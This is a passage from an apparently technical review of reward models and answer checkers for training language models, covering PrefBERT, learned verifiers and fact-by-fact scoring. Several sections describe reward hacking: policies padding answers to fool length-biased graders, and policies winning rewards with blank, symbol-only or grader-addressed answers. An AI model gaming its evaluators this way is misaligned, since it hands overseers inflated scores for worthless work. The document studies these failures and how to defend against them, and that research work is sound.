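A rating of 4 becomes 0.75. If PrefBERT predicts 0.60 for that answer, the squared error adds $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ to the sum. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward model, PrefBERT learns a fixed scale, though GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group.

PrefBERT's input doesn't include the question. Leaving the question out made AVA less accurate, and the loss could be larger for long answers, where the prompt often includes instructions. For example, one prompt in the study asks for a response in 66 words, and the only sign of that limit in PrefBERT's input is that the reference is 66 words long.

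Li and colleagues' published usage example for the model shows another risk. The reference is "The Frog Prince", and the candidate is a sentence linking the film *The Princess and the Frog* to the Grimm tale "Iron Henry". PrefBERT gives the candidate 2.16 out of 5, or 0.29 after rescaling. "Iron Henry" is another name for the Frog Prince story, so the answer may well deserve a higher score, depending on what the question was.

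### Where the ratings came from

Only part of PrefBERT's training data consists of human ratings, although Li and colleagues describe the data that way. They combined two datasets and trained PrefBERT on 80% of the result, which they report as 19,000 examples.

The human ratings in PrefBERT's training data come from MOCHA, a reading-comprehension dataset that was also used to test PEDANTS. For *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers read a passage, a question and a correct answer, then rated from 1 to 5 how well a model's answer captured the same information. The raters agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha averaging 0.82. But the answers are short, averaging between four and nine words in each of the six source datasets, although Li and colleagues call them "mid to long".

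The long answers come from the Preference Collection, which Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built from an earlier dataset in *Prometheus 2*. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) had made the earlier dataset almost entirely with GPT-4 in *Prometheus*. They wrote 50 grading criteria, and GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 and wrote 20 instructions for each. For every instruction, GPT-4 then wrote one answer meant to earn each score from 1 to 5, plus a second top answer to serve as the reference. The "rating" is the score GPT-4 was aiming for. The Preference Collection pairs the five answers to each instruction in all ten possible ways, which turns 100,000 answers into 200,000 pairs without adding new scores.

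People rated the short answers, but the ratings of long answers came from a machine. From long texts, PrefBERT in effect learns how far one piece of GPT-4's writing falls short of another.

Machine-made ratings can still be informative. Kim, Shin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter evaluator on such ratings, and its scores had a correlation of 0.897 with people's on a test with 45 grading criteria. On a broader test with human ratings, the same evaluator reached only 0.449, and its successors about 0.55. These evaluators also read the instruction and the grading criterion. An answer might be rated 2 because it isn't funny enough, or because it is too informal to send to a manager, but PrefBERT is trained on the 2 without the reason. Under squared error, its best prediction is the average rating for answers that look alike.

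The mix of human and machine ratings is unclear. The two full datasets contain about 240,000 examples, and 80% of them is about 193,000, ten times the stated number. Li and colleagues either took a small sample or misplaced a digit. Their model documentation also lists a third source that the paper leaves out, the short answers from PEDANTS.

### Training with four rewards

The policies were the chat-trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. About 29,500 training prompts came from three datasets:

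- ELI5 has questions from Reddit with users' replies.
- Alpaca has instructions with answers by an early OpenAI model.
- LongForm has texts that people wrote, matched with instructions that a language model made up to fit them.

Li and colleagues trained separate policies with ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT and GRM-llama-3B as the reward. They trained each policy for one pass with GRPO, using groups of four answers of up to 1,024 tokens. GRM-llama-3B (GRM from here on) is a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 80,000 preference pairs. It reads the prompt and the answer but no reference. They chose it because it had the best score for its size on RewardBench, a benchmark that predicted little in Frick and colleagues' experiment. They didn't report how well PrefBERT's scores matched held-out ratings before they used it to train policies.

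GPT-4 then rated the answers to all 3,346 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, and people rated a small sample. The table covers the 3-billion-parameter policies and, for comparison, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B.

| Reward | GPT-4, all | People, all | GPT-4, ELI5 | People, ELI5 | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 3.90 | 3.31 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.66 | 3.40 | 182 |
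| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 3.79 | 2.95 | 180 |
| GRM | 3.99 | 2.55 | 4.29 | 2.30 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 4.09 | 3.55 | 258 |
| Imitation of the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 2.19 | 2.00 | 146 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 4.13 | 3.61 | 4.39 | 3.85 | 220 |

By GPT-4's ratings, training on either older metric made the policy worse. The smaller policy's rating fell much further, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore. Li and colleagues suggest that the training signal was too weak, because the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training. That can't fully explain the decline, since a signal too weak to teach anything would have left the policy unchanged. More likely, the policy learned from small differences in reward that had little to do with quality, because GRPO magnifies such differences. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar, smaller decline when they trained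 a chat model on BLEU.

Imitation did worst of all, whereas in the BLEUBERI experiment it had worked about as well as reinforcement learning. The BLEUBERI policies started as raw base models and had good references to copy, while the models here could already chat and many of their references were casual Reddit replies. Such replies can apparently be useful to a learned evaluator even when they are not worth copying. On ELI5, imitating them lowered the rating GPT-4 gave the model's answers from 3.90 to 2.19, while training on PrefBERT's comparisons with the same replies raised it to 4.09.

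### How the policy exploited length

During training with GRM, the reward rose with the length of the answers. By step 60 the policy was writing as much as the limit allowed, and the reward levelled off at around 0.6. If the answers had also been improving in other ways, the reward could have kept rising after they stopped getting longer.

GRPO makes this kind of exploitation easy because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt's answers. When those answers differ only in length, a slight preference for length affects training as much as a strong one. Training keeps favoring longer answers until they all reach the length limit.

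*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier, undated draft of the study by Liang, Li and colleagues, gives more detail on the results. The GRM policy exceeded the word limit on every prompt that set one, usually writing about 700 words when the limit was below 100. Some of its summaries were longer than the passages they summarised. Several answers stopped midway because they ran out of tokens, and some contained stray Chinese characters.

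The prompt with the 66-word limit is a request for a petition to save *The Exorcist*, a cancelled television series. One response explained in 688 words that a work of fiction can't be saved by petition, and a person gave it a 1. The other was a 58-word appeal, which got a 4. GRM scored the long response higher (0.37 to 0.22), PrefBERT scored the short one higher (0.82 to 0.45), and ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave the two nearly equal scores. Li and colleagues picked this example to illustrate their argument, so it doesn't show how often PrefBERT ranks such pairs correctly.

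PrefBERT may have avoided the problem because of its training data. Kim, Shin and colleagues kept the answers for every score at a similar length, around 200 tokens, so that an evaluator couldn't learn to equate length with quality. But the comparison with a reference may have mattered more. ROUGE-L, BERTScore and PrefBERT all compare an answer with a reference, and the policies trained with them wrote answers averaging 180 to 258 words, not far from the references' average of 185. Only GRM scores answers without a reference. Training PrefBERT without references, or GRM with them, would show which explanation is right.

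A reference isn't sufficient protection, however, as the very long answers from Jiang and colleagues' keyword-counting run show.

### Why GPT-4 missed it

GPT-4 rated the GRM policy as highly as the PrefBERT policy, and clearly higher on ELI5, even though it was given the reference answer and its instructions mentioned conciseness and asked it to be as harsh as possible. It gave 92% of the GRM policy's ELI5 answers a 4 or 5, while people gave those scores to 15% of the ones they saw.

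The wording of the criteria probably contributed. Conciseness was one of five criteria, and two of the others included completeness. The prompt also explained conciseness partly as avoiding unnecessary repetition. By a simple count, about 4.2% of the GRM policy's two-word phrases were repeats, the lowest share of any system that people rated. A judge looking for repetition would therefore have had little reason to mark down a 700-word answer that kept adding new points.

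The larger cause is that GPT-4 and GRM seem to share a preference for long answers. Most of the starting model's answers must have been too short for this bias to matter, but training on GRM's scores made nearly every answer long. GPT-4 then overrated the trained model for the same long answers that GRM had over-rewarded.

GPT-4's preferences were further from people's when it chose between two answers than when it rated each one separately. In the draft, GPT-4's choices imply that the GRM policy would beat the PrefBERT policy 86% of the time. In the later paper, Li and colleagues derived the comparisons from GPT-4's separate ratings, and the figure is 54%. The figure from people's comparisons is 46%. The draft and the later paper report the same average answer lengths, so they presumably used the same answers.

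Across the seven systems in the table, the correlation between GPT-4's average ratings and people's is 0.69. Excluding the GRM policy raises it to 0.92, which fits Li and colleagues' view that the two otherwise agree closely. But much of that agreement comes from the imitation policy, which both GPT-4 and people rated poorly. GPT-4 and people ranked three of the systems (the starting model and the policies trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore) in opposite orders, although people's ratings of the three differ by no more than 0.1.

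A simple word count would have revealed the problem by step 60. Correcting GPT-4's ratings for length, as Lee and colleagues did with their human comparisons, might also have made the ratings more useful.

### How far the human ratings can be trusted

Four of the paper's authors served as the human raters, rating and ranking the seven systems' answers to each of 150 prompts, 50 from each dataset. The system names were hidden, but an author could easily guess which reward had produced a 700-word answer. The paper gives no figure for how well the raters agreed.

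The results also contain an arithmetic problem. These are the human verdicts on the PrefBERT policy:

| | ELI5 | LongForm | Alpaca | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.55 | 3.60 | 3.50 | 3.36 |
| Answers rated 4 or 5 | 60% | 55% | 55% | 51% |
| Win rate | 21.2% | 19.7% | 21.4% | 17.4% |

An overall average can't be lower than all of the averages that make it up. (The win rates are shares of a total of 100% across seven systems, so a typical system gets about 14%. They aren't simple averages, but an overall figure so far below all three is still odd.)

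The reported number of prompts also looks wrong, since the human results probably rest on about 80 prompts rather than 150. The overall share of answers rated 4 or 5 is 37.80% for the starting model, 41.46% for the policy trained on BERTScore and 13.41% for the one trained by imitation. None of these percentages is possible with 150 ratings, but they match 31, 34 and 11 out of 82. Most of the percentages for single datasets are multiples of 5 for ELI5 and LongForm and of 2.5 for Alpaca, which suggests 20, 20 and 40 prompts. With those numbers, the same three systems again have exactly 31, 34 and 11 answers rated 4 or 5. However, ROUGE-L's 53.0% on ELI5 doesn't fit, because it is impossible with 20 ratings.

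If the figures for the individual datasets are right, weighting them 20, 20 and 40 gives the PrefBERT policy an average of 3.54, compared with 3.25 for the starting model, 3.23 for ROUGE-L and 2.58 for GRM. PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L is then 0.31, not the 0.05 in the overall column, so the mistake may have made PrefBERT look worse than it was.

Even so, the GRM policy's low rating holds up. People gave it a lower average than the PrefBERT policy on every dataset, and the overall gap is between 0.8 and 1.0 points. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is a guess because the paper gives none, the gap is at least four times the standard error of a difference between two systems, which is about 0.19 with 80 prompts. The rankings are less unfavorable to the GRM policy, with an overall win rate of 14.8% against the starting model's 12.6%, although the paper's text places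 it second to last. On Alpaca, people rated 47.5% of its answers 4 or 5, the same share as for Qwen2.5-72B, so they evidently liked some of the long answers.

The case for PrefBERT over the older metrics is weaker. The policy trained with it has the highest average rating of the 3-billion-parameter models in either calculation, but its lead over the starting model (0.15 or 0.29) and over ROUGE-L (0.05 or 0.31) is at most about one and a half standard errors. Based on the overall win rates, people would prefer its answers to the ROUGE-L policy's 50.3% of the time. Li and colleagues also analyse 26 answers that people preferred to the starting model's, noting that they follow instructions better and read more smoothly. In the draft, these are 26 out of 30 selected examples, so the 58% win rate implied by the overall rankings is a better estimate than 87%.

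GPT-4's ratings show a much clearer improvement, from 3.59 to 3.98, over thousands of prompts, but they aren't independent evidence because PrefBERT learned from GPT-4 what a good long answer looks like. Support for the claim that PrefBERT lets small models match larger ones also varies between versions of the study. GPT-4 rates the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with PrefBERT slightly above Qwen2.5-7B in the paper (3.74 to 3.69) but well below it in the draft (2.99 to 3.30).

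In June 2026, Li's website still listed Li and colleagues' paper as a preprint and listed no correction to it. PrefBERT's documentation lists one other use of the model, as an evaluator in a study of video understanding, but Li led that study too.

### Habits that PrefBERT may have rewarded

The PrefBERT policy used headings, lists or similar formatting in 81% of its answers, compared with 29% for the starting model, 67% for the GRM policy and 47% for Qwen2.5-72B. The raters often found this formatting easier to read. But two of the policy's answers in the paper, about the Tesla Model 3 and types of AI, open with "Certainly!" and promise a "breakdown" of the subject. Li and colleagues say the Tesla answer's promotional tone makes it less clear.

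These could be early signs of reward hacking. PrefBERT learned from answers that GPT-4 had written to deserve a 5, and if those tended to be neatly formatted and enthusiastic, a policy could raise its score by copying their style without improving the content. The policy also made only one pass through the training prompts, which is a fairly short test for reward hacking. People rated the policy only at the end of training, so we can't tell from their ratings whether its answers were still improving or had started to get worse.

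## Answer checkers that compare a response with a reference

PrefBERT rates the general quality of a long answer. When a question has a short known answer, the reward can be 1 if the policy's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training with this kind of reward is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most early RLVR work used math problems, where a program with hand-written rules can compare the final answer with the reference.

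Rule-based checkers fail when a correct answer takes an unexpected form. In an example from *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the reference answer to a physics question was "4.9 J". A model answered "4.9 N·m", which is the same amount of energy, and the rules marked it wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average. They accepted 78% of right answers on the hardest dataset and below 60% on general science. The checkers also rejected more right answers as the models writing them got stronger, so rules become a worse reward as the model being trained improves.

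Rules can't check the answers to many questions. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data, and 45.4% of the questions from other subjects, had a single numerical answer that rules could check. The alternative is a learned checker, a language model that reads the question, the reference and the response, as GAVA does, and judges the response right or wrong.

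### Two trained checkers

Ma and colleagues collected about 230,000 questions with short answers from educational websites. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote eight solutions to each, and the researchers dropped questions where all eight were right or all eight were wrong. They trained General-Verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter checker, on Gemini's answers and its verdicts on them. General-Verifier writes out some reasoning before it gives a verdict.

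Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, General-Verifier accepted 78.7% and the rules accepted 22.2%. This measures only how many correct answers each one misses, so a checker that accepted everything would score 100%.

The gain in training was much smaller than the gain in agreement. After 120 steps of GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with General-Verifier scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, compared with 58.1% for one trained with the rules. On three other sets of tests, the two differed by 0.4 to 1.5 points. The rule-trained policy stopped improving on MMLU-Pro after about 60 steps, while the other kept improving, so a longer run might have shown a wider gap.

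Su and colleagues collected training data for their checker during a reinforcement learning run. The 7-billion-parameter policy being trained wrote four answers to each of 40,000 questions, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B judged them against the references. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter checker to reproduce these 160,000 verdicts. Because the policy changed as it learned, the data included a wider range of answers than a fixed model would have written.

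They then trained new policies on other questions, using several rewards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for policies trained with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO.

| Training | Mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Imitation of the references | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| Word overlap with the reference | 44.6 | 16.6 |
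| Rule: the answer must contain the reference | 58.5 | 26.3 |
| Verdicts of the 72B model | 61.6 | 28.4 |
| Verdicts of the 7B checker | 63.0 | 28.1 |
| Probabilities from the 7B checker | 62.9 | 30.0 |

The small checker was as good a reward as the model it had learned from. Its advantage over the rule grew as the training set increased from 20,000 to 100,000 questions. Accuracy on college subjects rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the checker but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule.

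Two features of the experiment favour the checker. First, the rule is crude, since the mathematics references average between 34 and 54 words and a correct answer could easily be worded differently. Second, the 72-billion-parameter model used to train the checker also graded the final tests, so a policy that had learned to exploit the checker's quirks might also score well on those tests. That model's verdicts agree closely with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa above 0.86), but only on ordinary answers.

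### Missed answers and empty ones

Huang and colleagues tested whether a learned checker could recover the correct answers that rules miss. In their hybrid setup, the rules check every answer first, and a language model checks only those the rules reject. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard after finding that they agreed almost perfectly with people's (a kappa of 0.93).

A policy trained with rules alone averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as a second checker, without fine-tuning it for the task, raised the average to 57.3% and made training about a quarter longer. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model to check answers better. It became more accurate, but the policy learned to exploit it. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's answers fell, and the run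 eventually collapsed. The best version of the policy, saved before the collapse, scored 55.6%, hardly better than with rules alone.

The policy had been getting single symbols and long runs of meaningless text marked correct. Huang and colleagues then tested a range of checkers on 13 kinds of worthless answer, including stray symbols, random characters, formatting code, confident claims that the answer is right, and instructions addressed to the grader. The precision and recall in the table cover only answers that the rules had rejected. The last column gives each checker's highest acceptance rate among six main kinds of worthless answer.

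| Checker | Precision | Recall | Worthless answers accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning model, untrained | 0.68 | 0.49 | 25.5% |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a checker | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 28.5% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.1% |

General-Verifier and xVerify are equally precise on genuine attempts, but only xVerify reliably rejects nonsense. xVerify gives its verdict immediately, while the other three write out reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can distort this reasoning, and that training on the verdict alone teaches a model to ignore irrelevant text features. When they used xVerify as the reward, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy did as well on a competition benchmark as any trained with another checker. GAVA and BEM also score answers without writing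 anything first, so they may share some of this resistance, but the study didn't include them.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just a phrase introducing a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct even though it was given the reference answer. The researchers then tested ten such content-free responses on a range of judges. These are the acceptance rates on Su and colleagues' college questions.

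| Judge | Average of ten responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Su and colleagues' 7B checker | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Su's checker learned from Qwen2.5-72B but accepts far fewer of these responses than its teacher does. It has an advantage here because its training questions came from the same source as the test questions. On another dataset, it accepted a blank response 11.5% of the time. General-Verifier's results also vary, and on one mathematics benchmark it accepted a blank response 66.8% of the time.

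Ordinary agreement figures miss this weakness, because models asked to answer a question hardly ever reply with a blank or a colon.

### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

A list of the worthless answers that a checker accepts doesn't show which ones a policy will learn to give. Huang's untrained reasoning model accepted plenty of them, and its policy never took advantage. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this by noting that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a policy already does occasionally. They multiply how often the starting policy produces a pattern, $\hat p$, by how often the checker accepts it, which is the checker's false-positive rate (FPR) for that pattern. They call the product the pattern's exposure. Multiplied by the number of responses in a training step, it gives the number of undeserved rewards to expect:

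$$\text{rewards per step} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 4% of the time and the checker accepts 63% of the time is rewarded about $256 \times 0.04 \times 0.63 \approx 6.5$ times per step. If the policy produces it only 0.3% of the time, it is rewarded about 0.5 times per step, and the policy may never learn to produce it more often.

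Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, integer-answer mathematics problems, seven judges and 14 kinds of worthless answer. The policy naturally produced these answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, which would mean fewer than 0.03 rewards per step even if a judge accepted every one. To make them more common, the researchers fine-tuned the policy before reinforcement learning on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that the frequency of each kind didn't depend on how readily judges accepted it.

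They then did 36 main runs of GRPO, each 300 steps long. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of the policy's test answers that showed the pattern and passed despite being wrong had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2. In 5 of the 12, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest starting frequency.

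In six further runs, each seeded with only two patterns, the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. In one run, the policy produced the first pattern 2.1% of the time and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems, for an exposure of 3.3 expected rewards per step. The judge accepted the second pattern on 90% of problems, but the policy produced it only 0.6% of the time, for an exposure of 1.35. As predicted, the pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. The number of steps before a pattern took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. For the pattern with an exposure of 6.5, the formula fitted to the main runs gives about step 41.

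The false-positive rate still helps distinguish the patterns a policy exploited from those it didn't. If one pattern of each kind is drawn at random from the 24 runs with the four main judges, the exploited one has the higher exposure 97.4% of the time and the higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time. The judge's overall accuracy on ordinary answers identifies the exploited pattern only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

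Lyu and colleagues also compared the two versions of Huang's small reasoning model. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, and exploited the version without fine-tuning in only one. A small version of xVerify was more accurate than either, at 98.5%, and no policy exploited it, so the comparison doesn't show that accuracy makes a checker easier to exploit.

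Exploitation happened only on hard problems, and the arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight responses, with a reward of 1 for each and 0 for the rest, then an accepted response has the advantage

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The factor of 8/7 appears because this version of GRPO uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight. An accepted response has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of the eight accepted ($q = 1/8$), but only 0.54 if six are accepted. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the checker accepts may be the only accepted response in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

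The trick may give the policy no advantage on easy problems. Judges accepted roughly 64% of the policy's early answers to these, slightly more than the 63% acceptance rate for the trick. On hard problems, they accepted about 21% of the early answers, so the trick passes three times as often. The easy and hard problems also came in different proportions from two sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

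The main limitation is the worthless answers seeded into the fine-tuning data. In the main runs, they replaced about a quarter of the examples, far more than ordinary training data would contain. Three comparison runs without seeding, against the most easily fooled judge, showed no exploitation in 300 steps. But the policies in Huang's and Zhao's experiments found their loopholes without seeding. Huang's policy was larger and took about 450 steps, so 300 steps with a small policy may not be enough. Exposure also predicts only which loophole takes hold first. In six runs, a pattern with a higher acceptance rate took hold later, and in some of them it replaced the first.

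### When errors slow learning and when they redirect it

Random checker errors narrow the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers. As long as the gap is positive, training should still improve the policy, but more slowly. If the gap is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, the policy learns to give wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* collects several tests of this rule.

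Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, which leaves a gap of only 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. It scored 72.0% on a standard benchmark, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. With half of the rewards reversed, it learned nothing, as the rule predicts. A Llama policy collapsed with only 30% reversed, which the rule doesn't predict, so the tolerance evidently depends on the model.

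Even when errors are random, false positives and false negatives (right answers rejected) have slightly different effects. Rad and colleagues (2026) trained policies to write code. With a gap of 0.3, the policies scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when rewards were accurate.

Policies can often learn to avoid false negatives that follow a pattern. When Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected answers in English, their policy switched to Chinese. Naturally occurring false negatives still do harm because correct methods go unrewarded. Correcting them raised one average benchmark score from 51.8 to 54.5.

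In Egashira's experiments with systematic false positives, the effect on accuracy depended heavily on the trigger. When the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the trigger was a common polite opening, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A third trigger worked only half of the time, and the policy did not learn to use it. This fits Lyu's account, because once the policy gets most questions right, such a trigger earns less reward than trying to answer the question.

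Some systematic false positives do little damage because a policy can't exploit them across many tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained policies to write programs, using either a small set of tests that some wrong programs pass or a much larger set. The small set inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But the share of rewards going to wrong programs didn't grow during training, and after 400 steps the two policies were within 0.2 points of each other on new tasks. Each wrong program passed only the tests of its own task, so learning it didn't help the policy pass any others, whereas a symbol that a checker accepts on most questions can be reused.

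The reward curve doesn't show which of these cases has occurred. Suppose a checker accepts 50% of a policy's answers and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are both accepted and right. If training raises acceptance to 60% but three-tenths of the accepted answers are now wrong, the reward rises by ten points while the share of answers both accepted and right falls to 42%. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that no method can detect the wrong answers using only the prompts, responses, verdicts and internal data of a training run. Correctness affects training only through the checker's verdicts, so the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. A person who glanced at the responses would notice a page of lone brackets, but they would be using their own judgement of correctness, which isn't part of that record.

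Checkers also depend on their references. Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced references with a model's own wrong answers, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Correcting the references was the only remedy that worked.

### Defences that researchers have tried

The hybrid arrangement recovers correct answers that the rules reject, but it doesn't protect against worthless ones. The rules reject a lone symbol and pass it to the language model, which may accept it. Huang's collapsed run used this arrangement. General-Verifier's training setup has a more direct safeguard, which gives any response without an identifiable final answer a reward of −0.5. An accepted answer also loses up to 0.5 if its length differs from the reference's. A policy could still be rewarded for putting a stray symbol where the answer belongs, but not for an opening phrase alone.

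Choosing a checker that resists worthless answers is probably the simplest defence. Huang and colleagues recommend rules where they work well, and otherwise a checker that gives its verdict directly. Such a checker may not improve the policy's accuracy much, however. According to *Checking the Checkers*, xVerify is far better than a standard set of rules at marking mathematics, but using it as the reward instead of those rules raised a policy's score by only 0.8 points.

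Training can also remove this weakness. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from Su's data, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. They added these examples to Su's 160,000 and trained new checkers. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted almost none of the ten content-free responses on any dataset, though none had appeared in its training. It still agreed with people on ordinary answers (a kappa of 0.90). Removing the question from the judge's prompt also helped a lot, while asking for reasoning or taking a majority vote did not. However, the early tests of AVA showed that leaving out the question makes judgments of some answers less accurate.

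Zhao and colleagues tested their checkers only on fixed sets of responses. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which Li, Wu and Liu tested a similar defence during training. They fine-tuned a judge on the strings that had fooled it. The average number of false positives in a GRPO run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. However, a new search still found strings that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

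Blocking loopholes one at a time has similar limits. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In the two runs where they blocked the previous winner, another pattern replaced it after only 10 steps in one and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three of the four runs, so a developer could at least use it to decide before training which patterns to block.

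To address the problem they identified, Moya and colleagues propose having a more reliable grader audit some of the accepted answers, then using the results to push the policy away from wrong answers and towards right ones. In their test on a language model, correctness had been falling while the reward rose, and the audits reversed the fall. This approach may require many checks. When Egashira and colleagues alternated a flawed checker with a perfect one, using the perfect one every ten steps turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

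A more radical option is to drop the checker and keep the reference. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) rewards a policy according to the probability it gives to the reference answer after writing out its reasoning. If the reference is "4.9 J" and the policy gives it a probability of 70%, the reward is 0.7. The resulting policies matched or beat those trained with a learned checker on several general and mathematical benchmarks. This method leaves no separate checker to exploit, but it shares a weakness with string matching, because a policy that usually writes the same answer as "4.9 N·m" gets little credit for being right.

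## Graders that score an answer claim by claim or criterion by criterion

A right-or-wrong verdict suits a short answer, but a long one can make dozens of statements, some true and some false. A grader can score a long answer by asking many narrow questions about it and adding up the verdicts. People agree with each other most on narrow questions, so each verdict should be more reliable than a rating of the whole answer. The questions can be about the facts the answer states or about a list of things a good answer should do.

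### Checking an answer fact by fact

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, divide an answer into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each. The score is the share of these facts that a chosen source supports:

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,],$$

where $A_y$ is the list of facts in answer $y$ and $C$ is the source, usually Wikipedia. In an example from *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), a model writes that Yo-Yo Ma, born in 1951 in Paris, is a renowned flutist. Only the birthplace is right (he was born in 1955 and plays the cello), so these three facts score 0.33.

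Freelancers first checked the facts by hand in biographies that three chatbots wrote about 183 people. Two freelancers agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the chatbot, and each biography cost about $4 to check. In the automatic version, one language model lists the facts, a search system finds Wikipedia passages about each one, and another model uses those passages to label the fact true or false.

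For each chatbot, the best automatic version came within two percentage points of the overall score that people gave, but the best version differed between chatbots. One version scored ChatGPT's biographies at 75.4%, while people scored them at 58.3%. Using ChatGPT as the checker gave more accurate verdicts on single facts but less accurate averages, because most of its errors were accepting unsupported facts. A less accurate checker got closer averages because its errors cancelled out, but verdicts on single facts matter more than averages when the evaluator is used as a reward.

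Tian and colleagues used FActScore to label training data. A language model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people, giving 45 pairs per person, and the higher-scoring biography in each pair became the preferred one for DPO. They did the same with answers to medical questions. With Llama 2, the average number of correct facts per biography rose from 12.2 to 17.1, and the number of incorrect ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0. Meta's chat version of Llama 2, trained on human preference labels, averaged 19.0 correct and 6.4 incorrect.

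Paid reviewers also checked answers that a Llama 1 model gave before and after this training. The table gives the percentage of facts that were correct.

| | FActScore, before | FActScore, after | People, before | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 66.9 | 92.1 | 58.2 | 84.6 |
| Medical answers | 53.4 | 80.6 | 66.2 | 83.8 |

On biographies, people found an improvement as large as the one measured by FActScore, but on medical answers they found one about two-thirds as large. They checked facts against a given Wikipedia article, so they would have missed any error that also appears in Wikipedia. Because the training used DPO, the model had little opportunity to exploit flaws in the score.

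A second version needed no source. It turned each fact into a question, asked a language model the question 20 times, and scored the fact by how often the most common answer appeared. Training this way made Llama 2's biographies 84.6% accurate, compared with 89.5% using Wikipedia, but they contained slightly fewer correct facts than before training. *Mask-DPO* (2025) uses such labels to train the model only on the correct facts in the chosen answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer, since a better answer can still contain errors.

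### Precise answers that don't help

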